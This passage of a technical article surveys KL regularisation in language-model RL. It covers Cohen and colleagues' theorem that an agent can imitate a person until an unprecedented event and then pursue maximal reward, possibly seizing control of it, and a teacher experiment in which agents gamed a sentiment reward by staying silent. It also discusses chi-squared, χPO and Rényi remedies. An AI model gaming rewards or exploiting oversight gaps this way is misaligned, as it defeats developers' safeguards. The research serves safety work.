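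- The divergence from the person to the imitator is −log(0.995), or about 0.005.
- The divergence from the trained model to the imitator is zero.
- The divergence from the trained model to the person is infinite, because the model sometimes does what the person never does.

Imitation training minimises forward KL divergence, which barely penalises an imitator for giving a little probability to actions that the person it imitates would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. Raising the probability of such an action from 0.5% to 5% requires a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 0.07 nats.

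### Why novelty makes the anchor weak

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealised imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the person behaves. It halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person's actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

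For any program that predicts the person well, we can write a second program that behaves identically until some event E first happens, and from then on acts to get nearly the maximum reward. The second program is Δ bits longer, because it also needs descriptions of E and the reward, the level of reward to aim for, and a fixed amount of code for finding a policy that achieves that level. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program.

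Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. When E does happen, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now pursue the reward. An agent that acts as those programs do has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × log 2. If Δ is 100 bits, this bound is about 69 nats, whether the agent takes a hundred actions or a million. Over a million actions, that averages about 0.00007 nats per action.

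The bound doesn't depend on how safe the person is, since the imitator can't rule out behaviour in a situation it has never seen. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate the person without using any of its KL allowance, wait for such an event, and then use all of it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

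The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward. A tight enough limit on total divergence would still restrain the agent. The theorem proves that there is a high-reward policy that diverges little from the reference model, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

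Quantilizers share the weakness, because their guarantee is relative to the same imitator. If the person would never do something, but the imitator does it once in 10,000 conversations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do it once in 1,000. But quantilizers resist the amplification much better. Suppose the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of 2^(−100). A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can follow that policy with at most ten times that probability, which is still negligible. A KL limit of 2.3, which is that quantilizer's divergence from the imitator, would allow an agent to follow the policy about 3.5% of the time.

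Some other measures of distance are worse than KL. Total variation distance measures only how much probability moves, so a limit of 0.1 lets a model spend 10% of the time doing something the reference would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person.

### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without fine-tuning, wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's reference model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

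The usual fixed penalty per token did not work. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore designed a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

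The agents with a budget of 20 learned to say nothing. When the teacher's message is empty, the student's reply tends to be empty too, and the classifier scores it as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so the agents can collect many of these rewards in one episode. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The agents with a budget of 10 used nearly all of it trying to enforce silence, with moderate but not complete success.

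The first few empty messages accounted for much of the agent's allowed divergence from Mixtral. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first teacher in each row.

| Comparison | Better (%) | More complex or unpredictable (%) |
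|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against the reference model | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| Budget 10 against the reference model | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7 | 14.3 |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The agents were silent about as often as before when the budget was 10, and more often when it was 20. Low divergence per token is therefore a poor sign of safety in long conversations, and they advise developers to track total divergence.

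A total divergence of 10 is roughly enough to make a behavior certain when the reference model shows it in only one of every e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues suspect, without having measured it, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents were further from real people than from Mixtral, as in the coin example.

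The experiment supports part of the theory, because it took little divergence to push the imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there. The silence is less telling, since an agent with a bad reward will usually do something undesirable. The experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple, and it includes no unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the full failure.

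### An imitator that assumes the worst

The proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the reference to a pessimistic imitator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. An agent with a finite KL divergence from this imitator can never take that action.

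If the set of plausible hypotheses includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Developers can make the set as likely as they want to always include the true hypothesis by also keeping hypotheses that are less plausible.

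The drawback is that the probabilities add up to less than one whenever the hypotheses disagree. The missing probability is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help. In a completely unfamiliar situation, it might give every action a probability of zero, and the agent could only ask. Cohen and others had already proved that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. Requests must therefore become rare, but perhaps slowly. A probability that falls as t^(−0.4) would be consistent with the theorem and would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million actions.

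Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a set of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also limits how far an agent can surpass the people it learns from.

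### Penalising large ratios more heavily

Other researchers keep the reference model but replace the KL divergence. They are also concerned about ordinary, bounded rewards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and points out that the KL-penalised optimum amplifies both. In a small example from the paper, training on a seemingly predictive reward lowers the share of acceptable answers.

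The main alternative is the chi-squared divergence. For a model p and a reference r, let

C = Σ p(y)² / r(y).

This is the average, over the model's own outputs, of how many times more likely each output has become. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2. The table compares it with KL divergence and with the largest ratio for any single output, which a quantilizer limits. The first row is the heavy-tailed example, and the second is a model that learns to refuse a dangerous request every time.

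| Change in behaviour | KL divergence | Average ratio, C | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring above a million go from one in a trillion to 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Refusals go from 2% to 100% | 3.9 | 50 | 50 |

A KL limit loose enough to permit the useful refusals in the second row also permits the exploit in the first. A limit of 50 on either ratio permits the refusals but blocks the exploit.

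The average ratio, C, also limits a reward model's error on the trained model's answers. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is ε, its average error on the trained model's answers is at most ε√C. For example, if ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the average error is at most 0.2. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) base a training method on a version of this inequality. Penalising C makes the model avoid answers whose scores the data can't support, a principle known as pessimism in the face of uncertainty.

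χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(p/r) with p/r + log(p/r) and clips the resulting margin. The added p/r term supplies the chi-squared penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some answers' probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that lets DPO train without a reward model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal model makes any answer at most about 1 + 1/β times as likely as the reference model does, up to a constant factor. At β = 0.1, that limit is about 11, compared with 22,000 for KL alone.

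Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers and n comparisons. In the table, n is 100 and β is 0.1. Two of the answers are rare in the data, so the reward model may confuse them, as it does here. The last two columns give the optimal model under each penalty.

| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference (%) | KL penalty (%) | χPO penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
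| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 93 |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 3 |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0.3 | 4 |

The true average reward is 0.26 for the reference model, 0.20 under the KL penalty and 0.47 under the χPO penalty. Doubling β raises the KL result to about 0.42, so careful tuning would fix most of the problem in this case. The paper also gives a harder example in which DPO fails at every value of β.

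### What the chi-squared guarantee requires

The theorem for χPO bounds how far the trained model's true reward can fall below that of any other model the developers might have wanted. The shortfall is at most of order √(C/n), where C is the average ratio for that other model and n is the number of comparisons. χPO can therefore match any model that the reference covers well, whereas the corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered model that training could produce.

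The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the compared answers come from the reference model.
- The network can represent the optimum, and training finds the best fit to the data.
- The rewards implied by the model's probabilities stay within a known range. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.
- Developers tune β for the model they want to match. Without that knowledge, the bound grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

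Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this type if preferences can form cycles. They also examine the common remedy of adding ordinary prediction training to DPO. Earlier guarantees for that combination assume that the set of possible models is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two models is also in the set. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and without it the combination can fail in the same way as DPO.

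Their experiment trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

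In the first row, the standard set-up for DPO, the methods perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO tolerates bad settings better, though it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards χPO, because the same β gives it a stronger total penalty, and its models stayed much closer to the reference. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would better isolate the effect of the chi-squared term.

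### Replies and tests from 2025 and 2026

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty when sampling answers, without retraining the model. Their method accepts or rejects each sampled answer so that the result approximates the chi-squared optimum. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off. They also prove that, for any method, some rewards consistent with the reward model's error ε lead to a shortfall of at least a quarter of ε√C, where C is the average ratio of the model they want to match. A better anchor can prevent some damage, but it can't supply missing information about good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

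The choice of divergence matters more when the model can move further from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that, in the worst case, its guarantee is strictly worse under a KL penalty than under a chi-squared penalty, but that the two divergences are similar when all the possible models stay near the reference. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defends regularisation in general, arguing that it rules out nearly deterministic models and leaves only those with a bounded ratio to the reference. However, that bound can be very loose with a KL penalty.

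In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order, when rewards are heavy-tailed. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of C, and the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order goes to infinity. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of suitable order also limits the reward if the chance of a score above t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants. This condition allows heavy tails when θ is below 1.

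That condition excludes power laws such as t^(−2), but Hölder's inequality shows which orders of divergence are enough for them. A limit on the order-2 divergence, chi-squared, bounds the average reward if the reward has finite variance. With a tail of t^(−2), the variance is barely infinite, so chi-squared is not enough, but any higher order is. For example, if the tuned model can make no output more than ten times as likely as the reference model does, the average reward can rise from 2 to no more than about 6.3.

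Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this by making rewards artificially heavy-tailed and by attacking reward models with chosen tokens. Higher orders reduced the inflation of extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. These results are evidence that the remedy works, but because the heavy tails were artificial, they don't show that developers commonly face the problem.

Developers can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to answers it can't evaluate reliably. A KL penalty improved results considerably with an ordinary reward model, but models trained with the pessimistic one did better without the penalty, and some good ones were far from the reference model. Distance from the reference is only a proxy for unreliable scores, so a KL penalty may be less necessary when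 the reward model accounts for its own uncertainty.

### When the reference model has the fault

In safety fine-tuning, the reference is often the model whose behaviour the developers want to change, so staying close to it preserves part of the fault. With bounded rewards, the KL-penalised optimum makes unwanted replies rarer but never removes them, as in the earlier chatbot example. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the same is true of χPO's mixed penalty.

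Capping how many times likelier an output can become than it was under the reference model can preserve much more of that model's behavior. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 sets this cap at 10. If the reference model refuses a dangerous request 2% of the time, the quantilizer refuses at most 20% of the time and complies at least 80% of the time, even with a perfect scorer. Full refusal would require a cap of 50, which would also let a rare harmful output become 50 times as likely. A much tighter cap is enough if developers first use supervised training to make refusals common and then adopt the resulting model as the reference. If that model already refuses 90% of the time, a cap of about 1.11 allows full refusal.
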